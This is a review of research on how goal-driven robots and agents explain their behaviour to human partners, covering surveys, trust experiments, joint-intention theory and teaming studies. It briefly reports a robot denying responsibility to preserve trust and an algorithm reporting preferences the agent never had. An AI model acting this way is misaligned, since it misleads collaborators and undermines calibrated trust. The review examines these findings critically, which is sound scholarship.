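| Valuing and beliefs | Top |
| Valuing, beliefs, desire and link | Middle |
| Valuing only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Bottom |
| Beliefs and desire | Bottom |

Explanations in the same position did not differ significantly. In a statistical model of the rankings, including a valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times higher. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while a link cut them to about a third. The estimate for links is hard to interpret, because only the longest explanation contained one and people may have disliked its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend dropping links yet.

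Valuings probably had such a large effect partly because of the story. SAM believed that there was no bicycle and that there was money for the bus. These beliefs ruled out cycling and made the bus possible, but the user could still have walked. Only the valuing explained why SAM chose the bus over walking. If the footpath had been flooded, a belief about the flood could have explained the choice instead.

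These rankings only partly support Winikoff and Sidorenko's view that single-factor explanations are too short. People ranked a valuing with beliefs above either part alone, but they ranked a valuing alone above beliefs with a desire, so the number of factors mattered less than whether they answered the question. The navy instructors, who averaged 1.3 elements when writing their own explanations, may have wanted to read longer explanations than they wrote.

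Adding SAM's desire to explanations that gave its beliefs didn't significantly improve their ranking, whereas adding a goal helped in the household survey. This is probably because SAM's desire to let the user catch the bus was easy to guess from the ticket. The household goals may have been less obvious.

The goal-tree algorithm can report a preference the agent never had, and this problem is more serious because people like valuings. People rating such an explanation can't tell that the preference is invented, so they may well score it above the true explanation.

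### When should an agent explain?

Participants in all of these studies received an explanation whether they wanted one or not. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also asked when people want one. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a household robot in a kitchen. In one example, the user asks the robot to move used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

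Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If half of people wanted an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77 percent would want one at the next level up. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis covers 120 answers from only 33 people and does not appear to allow for some people being more curious than others. The direction of the result is still what one would expect.

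The usefulness ratings differed far more than in the earlier studies:

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The high-level goal scored almost as low as restating the action. The user in the example had set that goal herself, so she learned nothing from hearing it. The low score is therefore evidence against repeating the user's own instruction, not against citing goals in general. This is compatible with Kaptein's result, because Kaptein's robot gave the goal directly above each action, and the listener had not supplied that goal. The kitchen robot's more specific goal of opening the dishwasher might have scored much better.

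Participants also saw the six explanations together, so an explanation that gave only the goal may have looked worse beside a fuller one than it would alone. Explanations with extra detail scored lower than those with only the key factors, but well above the goal alone. Leaving out the relevant fact seems to lower ratings more than adding a few irrelevant ones.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, which they implemented in Jason. The first decides whether to explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to follow it:

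1. When the robot adopts a plan, it looks at each pair of neighbouring actions in it.
2. If the later action is not in the set for the earlier one, the robot marks it for explanation.
3. It adds the later action to the set, on the assumption that the user will expect it next time.

If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair once. The designer can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, so that the robot doesn't explain them. The designer can also keep separate sets for different users, since a person who ordered the cleaning expects the robot in the kitchen but someone else in the house may not.

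The warehouse robot example shows two weaknesses of this method. First, the algorithm as written compares only actions within one plan, so it misses the robot's most surprising move, which is to switch plans by abandoning a delivery and heading for the charger. Comparing each action with the last one the robot performed, whichever plan it belonged to, would solve this. Second, after one explanation, the algorithm permanently treats that pair of actions as unsurprising. If the robot had explained a trip to the charger when its battery was low, it would not explain the same trip when its battery was full.

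The second algorithm decides what to say about a marked action:

1. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt the current plan and the plans above it.
2. It looks forward from the marked action to the first action that changes one of those conditions.
3. It returns the conditions, along with the actions up to and including that one.

In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and opening the door changes it. The robot can therefore say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." This is more informative than repeating the user's original goal because it connects the odd movement to a fact about the kitchen.

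For the warehouse robot, the same steps would give something like "My charge is low and I know of no spare battery, so I am going to the charger to dock." This explains the charging well but leaves out the suspended delivery, which belongs to a different plan. The algorithm also cannot identify which conditions are key, so in a deep hierarchy of plans it could return a long list, closer to the "many current beliefs" that people rated at 3.88. Wang and colleagues have shown that the algorithms run in a simulated household but have not yet tested the explanations on people.

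### What a stated preference can show

Ratings are a good way to find out when an explanation lacks something. People consistently gave low scores to restatements, and in the kitchen survey they also noticed when a robot repeated their own instruction. A designer can find such faults with little effort, before anyone has built the robot. People's tastes also matter because a worker who finds a robot's messages tiresome may stop listening to them.

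Preferences depend on which explanations people are offered. The families in Kaptein's study could not choose a goal and a belief together, and Kopecka and colleagues offered no valuings. A designer who read only one of these studies could easily mistake its most preferred option for the best possible explanation.

Participants in these studies also didn't have to act on the explanations they heard. The worker at station 4 has to decide whether to wait for her brackets, and she may need a less satisfying message that tells her when they will arrive. Her ratings of an explanation can't show whether it helps her decide. Winikoff warns that people may prefer less effective explanations, and found in 2026 that contrastive answers led to higher trust than full ones, even though people did not consistently prefer them. The children who used Kaptein's system for several months followed its suggestions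 more often when it gave no explanation.

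## Experiments on trust, understanding and compliance

A good explanation would lead the worker at station 4 to wait for her brackets when the robot is right about how long it will take, and to fetch them herself when it is wrong. Most experiments do not fully measure this effect.

### What the experiments measure

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | People rate statements such as "I trust the autonomous system" | They may trust an agent that is often wrong |
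| Self-rated understanding | People rate how well they understand the agent | They may be mistaken |
| Tested understanding | People predict what the agent will do, or find its fault | The test may cover only easy cases |
| Belief in correctness | People say whether the agent did what it should | They may approve of an error |
| Compliance | Researchers count how often people follow the agent's advice | The count includes bad advice |

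Self-rated understanding is the least reliable of these measures. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) asked people how well they understood a simulated robot's decisions. Among those who received no explanations, the average rating was 5.82 out of 7 when the robot was always right and 3.66 when it sometimes made mistakes. Both groups were told equally little about how the robot worked, so people apparently felt they understood it better simply because it was right.

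More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is following an AI system when it is wrong or less capable than the person, from under-reliance, which is ignoring it when it would do better. Aiming for trust alone can reward bad behaviour. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), denying responsibility was the robot's most effective response to a failure for maintaining people's trust.

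Researchers can test whether people's trust in an agent is appropriate only if the agent is sometimes wrong. Many experiments on goal-based explanation lack such an agent, including the most direct test of explanations from a goal tree.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff tested the contrastive algorithm's explanations with three groups of people, who received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, they said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they completed a longer trust questionnaire. Finally, all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

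Of 161 responses, Winikoff analysed 104. He removed 30 people who had failed at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 whose answers to the short and long trust questions were inconsistent. The median scores on the longer questionnaire, from 1 to 5, were:

| System | No explanation | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.67 |

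The paper reports the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places, but they are the lowest either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation. Winikoff nevertheless states in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. The medians were lower with full explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

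There is somewhat better evidence that full explanations made people doubt the system's decisions. The table gives the number of reasons in each explanation and the significant differences in whether people thought the system had acted correctly.

| What the system did | Reasons: full / contrastive | Preferred explanation | Belief that it acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 / 1 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
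| Mixed them by hand | 3 / 1 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 / 1 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 / 1 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Handed over supplies | 7 / 3 | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Flew to the depot for supplies | 7 / 2 | No clear preference | No significant difference |

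For the spatula and the charging station, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, but those who had received the full explanation were less confident in the system than those who had received no explanation. These results are compatible because the first compares two explanations, while the second compares an explanation with none.

Winikoff compared the full and contrastive groups 26 times, on quality, level of detail, trust, understanding and correctness, and found five significant differences. If the two kinds of explanation had identical effects, there would typically be one or two. The effects therefore probably do differ, but none of the five results would remain significant after a strict correction for all 26 tests. The two trust results would remain significant after a standard correction for those two tests alone. The finding that full explanations lowered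 belief in correctness is weaker, because it would not remain significant after a correction for the six scenarios.

The exclusions are also a concern, because the last 27 were based on answers people gave after reading the explanations. If full explanations left some people unsure how much to trust the drone, those people might have answered inconsistently and been excluded. The reported averages imply that 34 people remained in the contrastive group and 35 in each of the others, so no group lost many more people than the others. But the explanations could still have affected which people each group lost.

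People who trusted technology in general tended to trust the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38) more. One worker may therefore trust a robot too much and another too little, even when it gives both the same explanation.

### Explaining unwelcome behaviour

Winikoff's systems mostly did what anyone would expect. Explanations may have more effect when an agent does something its collaborator dislikes.

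*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020) studied a social robot whose behaviour was sometimes surprising or undesirable. The robot either stated its action, gave a reason for it (a strategy or a need), or combined the two in a causal explanation. All three types of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable to observers. The combination had the largest effect, and the other two were about equally effective.

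This result seems to conflict with the household surveys, in which people gave low ratings to explanations that only restated the action. But the surveys described each action in words and asked about the explanation, whereas Stange and Kopp asked about the behaviour. If an observer can't tell what a robot is doing, naming the action is informative. It is harder to say whether people were right to find the behaviour more desirable. A good reason should make an interrupted delivery more acceptable, but a good-sounding excuse for a fault might have the same effect.

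Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, came very close to the warehouse case. In their firefighting game, 38 people worked with a robot that at one point declined to help because it was evacuating someone else. Half the players were told only that it was busy. The other half heard about the evacuation, which made theirs a goal-based explanation. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

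| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The competing goal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered significantly better with it (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have shown little effect from the explanation.

A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Webb and colleagues take this as a further sign that the explanation helped, but the two drops are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from its being more polite.

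An agent can also explain its mistakes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent when it acknowledged its failures, especially the last two. This was true whether it named the fault ("I didn't fully close my gripper") or said only that something might have gone wrong. When it named a planning or gripping fault, it also corrected the mistake, so it is unclear how much the words contributed to the ratings.

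These explanations cited faults rather than goals. The robot failed just as often whether or not it acknowledged its failures, but some of the extra trust may still have been deserved, since a robot that detects its own mistakes needs less supervision.

### Explaining advice by the listener's own goals

When an agent gives advice, the person has to carry out the action. Amal Abdulrahman and her colleagues at Macquarie University argue that the agent should explain its advice by citing the person's goals and beliefs instead of its own. They built a virtual advisor called Sarah, which recommends ways for students to manage study stress.

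In *Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention* (Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin, 2021), the agent Sarah first asks about a student's beliefs and goals. The student might say, for example, that studying in a group is a waste of time. Sarah then recommends a suitable activity. When the student asks why, Sarah cites a belief ("you think...") or a goal ("you want to...") and explains how the activity could help. Because the student's answers determine the recommendation, this kind of explanation can be faithful even though it doesn't mention Sarah's own goals.

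The researchers compared explanations that cited beliefs, goals or both. Students rated how often they intended to join a study group, exercise and meet new people, before and after talking to Sarah. The change in intention depended on the kind of explanation, the student's circumstances, their relationship with Sarah, the activity, and how much they already intended to do it.

Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2023) later suggested a more specific rule in *Changing users' health behaviour intentions through an embodied conversational agent*. If a student doesn't want to do something, the explanation should cite a goal it would serve. If the student wants to do it but something stands in the way, the explanation should address the student's belief about that obstacle. For example, a student who sees no point in exercising may need to hear that it could help with her goal of sleeping better,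 while one who believes he has no time needs a reason to think he could fit it in. The researchers say this finding needs further testing.

The group had earlier examined whether students responded to the explanation or just to a friendly advisor. *Belief-based agent explanations to encourage behaviour change* (Abdulrahman, Richards and colleagues, 2019) compared an empathic advisor with a neutral one, both of which cited students' beliefs. Students came to trust the advisor regardless of how much rapport they felt, and nearly all the recommendations significantly increased their intention to change. Since both advisors gave explanations, the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

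Students who intend to exercise also often don't. Greater compliance was desirable here mainly because wellbeing specialists at the university had designed the recommendations. The same technique could make bad advice more persuasive by connecting it to something the student already wants.

### When the agent is sometimes wrong

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested this with online participants who searched a simulated town for threats. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Participants could put on protective gear before going in, which took time, or go in without it and risk being killed and having to start again. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen, declaring a dangerous building safe.

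Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, report results for 202 people and four kinds of message. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the agent can't observe everything that matters.) The two papers share most of their participants, so they count as one experiment. For the faulty robot, the results were:

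| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust (1 to 7) | Robot's advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Chemical sensor and camera readings, with consequences | 4.28 | 77% | 74% | 43% |
| Chemical sensor, camera and microphone readings | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| How confident it was | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Judged by trust scores alone, the last two explanations look harmful. People told how confident the robot was trusted the faulty version almost as much as the perfect one (6.15 against 6.18). Without explanations, the faulty robot scored 4.31 and the perfect one 6.39, so the explanations removed a difference in trust that should have been there.

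Their decisions suggest otherwise. The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7 percent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who heard its confidence did better than that, which means they must have overruled some of its mistakes. The averages allow a rough estimate of how many:

```
errors overruled = (correct decisions − advice followed + robot's error rate) / 2
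```

With no explanation, this gives (71.9 − 74.2 + 16.7) / 2 = 7.2 percent of all decisions, or about 43 percent of the robot's errors. With the confidence level, it gives 12 percent of decisions, or about 72 percent of the errors. By the same arithmetic, people accepted about 78 percent of the robot's correct advice without an explanation and 96 percent with one. The estimate is rough because people who died had to search buildings again, which would change the error rate. Even so, people who saw the confidence level seem to have relied on the robot more often and more selectively. Their higher trust may have been reasonable, because a faulty robot is more useful if it reports its confidence.

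The two-sensor explanation failed because it didn't help people decide. If the camera detected no gunmen, they still couldn't tell whether there were none or the camera had missed them. A microphone that picked up a hostile conversation could resolve that doubt. The two-sensor explanation was also the only one to mention consequences for the person's safety and time, which were among the robot's goals. But the comparison is not a fair test of citing goals, because the researchers removed the sentences about consequences when they added the microphone.

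People could work with the robot without understanding it. Those who heard only a confidence level rated their understanding at 5.51, versus 3.66 with no explanation. But a percentage doesn't explain how the robot decides, so they would not have known that the camera needed repair.

The design had weaknesses. The researchers added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the first round had shown little effect, so those groups took part later than most of the people they were compared with. All 18 participants with incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. If the least patient people gave up reading the explanations, those who remained may have been more careful than average.

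More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. One planner was always right and the others were right half the time. People trusted the reliable planner far more, and explanations made no significant difference to their trust in an unreliable one. Explanations raised the average number of plans people judged correctly from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2, but each explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and people saw it before they judged. An agent that had detected an error in its plan would presumably not propose it, so this result shows little about explanations in practice.

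He and colleagues gave 248 people a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote out a plan before acting, and some participants could edit the plan or take part in carrying it out. Their involvement helped fix faulty plans, but it did not make them more likely to trust correct results and distrust wrong ones. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people. A plan resembles a goal-based explanation given in advance, and it can be easy to follow even when it is wrong.

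*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) separated good reliance from bad by letting people answer a question, see an AI system's suggestion and then change their answer. When given text explanations, people who had used AI before switched to a correct suggestion 51.1 percent of the time and to a wrong one 36.9 percent of the time, so they distinguished between the two, but not well. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Many participants followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction, whether it communicated with low or high transparency.

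*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that may explain such results. In that experiment, people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. The faulty robot's teammates evidently used the content, since the two-sensor explanation did not increase their trust in the robot. One likely reason is that they learned the outcome every time they entered a building and could check the robot's explanations against it. But a person who uses an agent to book a flight may not discover a mistake until much later.

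### Why explanations sometimes fail to help

Winikoff suggests that full explanations may be too long or complex, but length alone doesn't explain his results. Explanations with seven reasons made no significant difference to whether people thought the drone was right, while those with four reduced their confidence. People given full explanations were also no more likely than the contrastive group to find the level of detail wrong. In the delivery experiment, a long explanation was the response most likely to repair trust after a failure, perhaps because it described what the robot was doing to put things right.

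Long explanations may also have done worse because they repeated what people already knew. Kaptein and colleagues proposed repetition as a reason children followed their system's advice less often when it came with explanations. Winikoff's participants had already read most of the facts in the explanations. For instance, the description of the hand-mixing scenario mentioned that the robot had no mixer. But the contrastive explanation consisted of that same fact, and people preferred it. Repetition may make long explanations tedious, but it can't be the only reason they did worse.

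The preferences could be due to a mismatch between the foil in the contrastive explanation and the alternative participants had in mind. In the spatula scenario, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was done, and only the full explanation included this. However, full explanations have no foil, so a mismatch can't explain why they sometimes did worse than no explanation.

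Some of the full explanations also contained confusing statements. In both supply scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but one reason it gave was that it had a task to guide the responder. On its way to the charging station, it said that it had received no new requests but didn't say what would happen to the responder it had just agreed to guide. A reader with no explanation could assume that the drone had dealt with this. Such details might have lowered trust in the drone, though not in the pancake robot.

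There may be a simpler reason why neither kind of explanation did better than no explanation. Winikoff's systems behaved sensibly and his participants had no decisions to make, so an explanation had little to add. Explanations also made no significant difference with Wang, Pynadath and Hill's perfect robot. They helped when the robot could be wrong and the person could do something about it. For the worker at station 4, "I found no spare at the bench" is most useful when she can see a spare behind the toolbox.

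## Experiments on teamwork and joint action

The worker at station 4 can't do her job until the robot has done its own, so she needs some information from it whether or not she asks. Theories of joint action, in which two or more parties coordinate towards a shared goal, describe what partners have to tell one another. Experiments on human-agent teams have tested whether sharing this information helps the team get more done.

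### The duty to tell a partner

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue that matching individual intentions are not enough for joint action. In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away without telling B. Because either driver could drop out silently, each may misread the other. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A has given up. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

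Their remedy is the *joint persistent goal*. It relies on mutual belief, which means that both partners believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. In words, the definition is:

Two agents, x and y, have a joint persistent goal p, for reason q, if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be. They must also go on mutually believing that each has p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

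x has p as a weak goal if x
    does not believe that p is true, and wants it to be; or
    believes that p is true, and wants this to be mutually believed; or
    believes that p can never be true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
```

Suppose *p* is that the brackets reach station 4, and the robot discovers that the stores have none left. The duty to tell the worker then follows in a few steps:

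1. The robot believes that the delivery is impossible, so it stops wanting to make it.
2. The worker doesn't know this, so there is no mutual belief that the delivery is impossible.
3. Until there is, the robot must still have the delivery as a weak goal.
4. It neither wants to make the delivery nor believes that it has done so. The only case left is that it wants the impossibility to be mutually believed.
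5. It therefore has a new goal of informing her, which lasts until the two of them mutually believe it.

The same argument applies when one partner knows that the goal has been achieved. Cohen and Levesque (1991) continued the theory in *Teamwork*, and lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone give a version in which a partner must also tell the other if they find that the goal has become irrelevant. If a supervisor tells the robot that the order for station 4 has been cancelled, the robot must tell its partner before leaving for another job.

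An agent that can change its goals will have to tell the worker about a goal's status more often than one that can't. But it has to report only the status, so it can say "The brackets aren't coming" without giving a reason, unless the worker wouldn't believe it otherwise.

The definition also doesn't clearly cover a delay. A robot that leaves to recharge still has the goal of delivering the brackets eventually, so it hasn't given up the joint goal and has no duty to report. The duty does apply if the goal was to deliver them by 11:00 and the robot no longer can. Levesque and colleagues also define a stronger state, joint intention, in which the partners mutually believe throughout that they are carrying out the action. They expect people to maintain this belief with small signals such as "Uh-huh". A robot that turns round halfway down the aisle undermines the belief and would have to say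 something to restore it.

The theory assumes that a partner can always get the message through, which is reasonable in a warehouse but not for an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) also shows that joint behaviour can occur without standard common belief (another name for mutual belief), and replaces it with a variant tied to the partners' actions. This changes what partners must believe and when, but does not permit a robot to abandon a shared goal without telling its partners.

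### Plans that fit together

On Bratman's account, shared cooperative activity requires more than a common goal. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as responsiveness to one another, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The partners must also intend their subplans to mesh. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people who both intend to paint a house together don't yet share an intention, because one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. In his lecture slides, Bratman allows that the subplans may not mesh at first, as long as each partner intends that they will.

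If the robot leaves the brackets on a rack while the worker waits for them at the station, the two share a goal but have incompatible subplans. She needs to know that the brackets are on the rack, and repeating the goal wouldn't tell her that. But partners don't need each other's deeper reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of rival parties passing a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable.

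Philosophers disagree about whether one partner may withdraw alone. Margaret Gilbert requires everyone's agreement, so the robot could not withdraw just by informing the worker. The encyclopedia describes a weaker condition, under which one partner may revise the shared intention when circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think that partner has made a mistake. This condition supports explanation better than the joint persistent goal does, because hearing the robot's reason lets the worker catch a mistake, as with the spare battery behind the toolbox.

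In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) turned ideas like these into requirements for designers. Partners must agree to work together, which obliges anyone who is dropping out to signal it. They must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers, which warn other drivers not to rely on their usual predictions but don't convey the driver's goal or reason.

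Klein and colleagues note that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. Goal reasoning has this drawback, which gives such an agent a strong reason to make its intentions obvious. They also want warnings earlier than the joint persistent goal requires. In their example, aircraft automation compensates for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of what it can do and the crew has to take over late and unprepared. Level flight was still possible until then, so Levesque and colleagues' definition did not require the automation to report anything.

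### Sharing goals or sharing beliefs

Blocks World for Teams is a simulated task in which a team searches rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them in a set order. Researchers can control what the teammates tell each other, so they can compare messages about goals ("I'm going to get the red block") with messages about beliefs ("There is a red block in room 3").

In *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action*, Li, Sun and Miller (2016) added blocks that took more than one agent to move out of a room. In teams of software agents, sharing goals improved efficiency more than sharing beliefs did. Sharing goals also made teams of humans and agents more efficient. Sharing both goals and beliefs worked less well in these mixed teams than sharing goals alone, which Li and colleagues attribute to information overload.

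This is the most direct evidence that goal content helps a team, because the experiment varied what the messages contained. The advantage probably comes from coordination, since a partner who knows which block the agent is after can avoid fetching the same one or help lift it. Software agents benefited too, so the effect doesn't depend on people finding goals a natural way to explain behaviour. The effect comes from announcing goals, not from explaining why the agent has them. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, mentions an earlier study by Harbers and colleagues in the same testbed, in which agents explained their behaviour. People's experience improved, but team performance did not always improve.

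Military research has mostly used a different scheme, the situation-awareness-based transparency model of Jessie Chen and her colleagues. It divides what an interface shows into three levels: the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning, and what it expects to happen. According to *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019), these levels correspond to perceiving, comprehending and projecting a situation. Verhagen's review of experiments on disclosing an agent's reasoning found largely consistent results. Operators performed better and trusted the agent more when it disclosed more, and their workload did not increase.

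However, these results provide little evidence about goals. When a study adds the levels cumulatively, every group sees the goals, so any improvement comes from the reasoning or the predictions. In the studies Verhagen reviewed, the agents assisted a human operator, and none of the studies measured the whole team's performance.

A robot that chooses its own goals within a team would be a harder test. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes one designed to accompany soldiers. When the robot overhears a shout such as "Enemy sniper", it works out what has happened, infers the squad's new plan and chooses a matching goal, so the soldiers don't have to stop and brief it. But none of its five main components reports the new goal to the squad, who would have to infer it from the robot's actions.

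### What RescueBot said and what it changed

In Verhagen's first team experiment, 72 people each worked online with a simulated robot called RescueBot to find eight victims and bring them to safety in the right order within ten minutes. Everyone did two versions of the task. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate drop zone. In the high-interdependence version, they shared one list of victims and one drop zone, and the robot needed help because it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults and couldn't tell injured baby boys from girls.

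Each person worked with one of four versions of RescueBot:

- **Silent:** it only asked for help when it needed it.
- **Transparent:** it also reported what it was doing and what it had found, as in "Moving to area 3".
- **Explainable:** it added a reason every time, as in "Moving to area 3 to pick up the injured woman".
- **Adaptive:** it dropped most reasons after giving them once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

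Verhagen paused each task twice to ask questions about the robot, such as where it was and which victims it had found. The share of correct answers measured people's situation awareness. Team performance combined the time left, the number of victims rescued and whether they were rescued in the right order. Reliance was the share of victims that the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for low interdependence, then for high. Trust, reliance and performance are average ranks among all 144 results, and a higher rank means more trust, more reliance or better performance.

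| RescueBot | Awareness (%) | Workload (0–100) | Performance (rank) | Trust (rank) | Reliance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18 / 56 | 39 / 45 | 69 / 42 | 33 | 56 |
| Transparent | 42 / 59 | 35 / 39 | 93 / 62 | 85 | 70 |
| Explainable | 47 / 71 | 30 / 37 | 99 / 65 | 84 | 78 |
| Adaptive | 44 / 69 | 34 / 37 | 89 / 61 | 88 | 86 |

People trusted all three robots that communicated significantly more than the silent one, and felt they understood them significantly better. Giving reasons made no detectable difference to either measure compared with only reporting actions. Workload did not differ significantly between the four versions, though it was lowest on average with robots that gave reasons.

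The effect on team performance was not significant either. Teams with the silent robot ranked lowest in both tasks, so there may well be a real benefit that groups of 18 were too small to detect. In Verhagen's statistical model, each extra percentage point of awareness went with 0.27 points of performance when interdependence was high. The explainable robot's teammates scored 15 points higher on awareness than the silent robot's. Even if awareness caused the improvement, that difference would add only about 4 points of performance. Trust did not significantly predict performance.

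With high interdependence, only the explainable robot produced significantly better awareness than the silent one. Verhagen attributes this to repeated explanation, but the adaptive robot's teammates scored almost as well (69 percent, against 71 percent with the explainable robot) after hearing most reasons only once. The general rise in awareness with high interdependence is also hard to interpret, because three of the eight questions changed. Two of the new questions were about which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this when it asked for help.

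The comparison between the transparent and explainable robots tests the effect of adding reasons in general, not goals specifically. Only four of the 14 reasons plainly stated a purpose, such as "to pick up the injured woman". Others cited a belief, a rule or a limitation, such as the robot's short sensor range.

### Telling people what they want

An agent can also talk about its partner's goals. In the warehouse, the robot might say, "I think you are trying to finish this batch before the break." *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) compared an agent that shared which goals it thought its human teammate might have, one that did so only on request, and one that never did. People felt that they collaborated better when the agent shared these guesses, but their performance did not improve significantly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly found that giving an agent driven by a language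 model the ability to reason about its partner's mind improved people's understanding of the agent but did not significantly affect the team's results. In that study, people worked with the agent in real time in a shared workspace.

This needn't conflict with the Blocks World results. People generally know their own goals. Hearing the agent's guess at those goals shows them whether it has understood. This is reassuring and occasionally lets them correct the agent, but it doesn't tell them which block the agent will fetch next.

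### Before, during or after

Studies of goal communication often combine three kinds of message that a collaborator would use quite differently:

| Kind of message | In the warehouse | What the worker can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement beforehand | "I am about to recharge. Your brackets will be 25 minutes late." | Change her plans before the delay costs her anything | It interrupts her |
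| Continuous display | A screen on the robot reads "Recharging, then station 4" | Check it when it suits her | She may not look |
| Explanation afterwards | "I was late because I had to recharge." | Judge the decision and ask for a different one next time | It is too late to fetch the brackets |

RescueBot's messages, shown in a chat window beside the map, included both announcements ("Moving to area 3 to pick up the injured woman") and explanations after the fact ("Found the injured woman in area 3 because you told me she was here"). The experiment can't separate their effects. Verhagen suggests that the announcements may be why people left more victims to the robot, since someone who knows RescueBot is on its way to a victim doesn't need to go too. If so, the benefit came from coordinating plans rather than from understanding the robot's reasons.

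Butchibabu (2016) cites a series of studies in which high-performing human teams shared information before anyone needed it, instead of waiting for a request. These teams may simply be better at guessing what their partners will need, so a poor team wouldn't necessarily improve by talking sooner. An agent that announces everything early would also share a lot of information that turns out not to matter.

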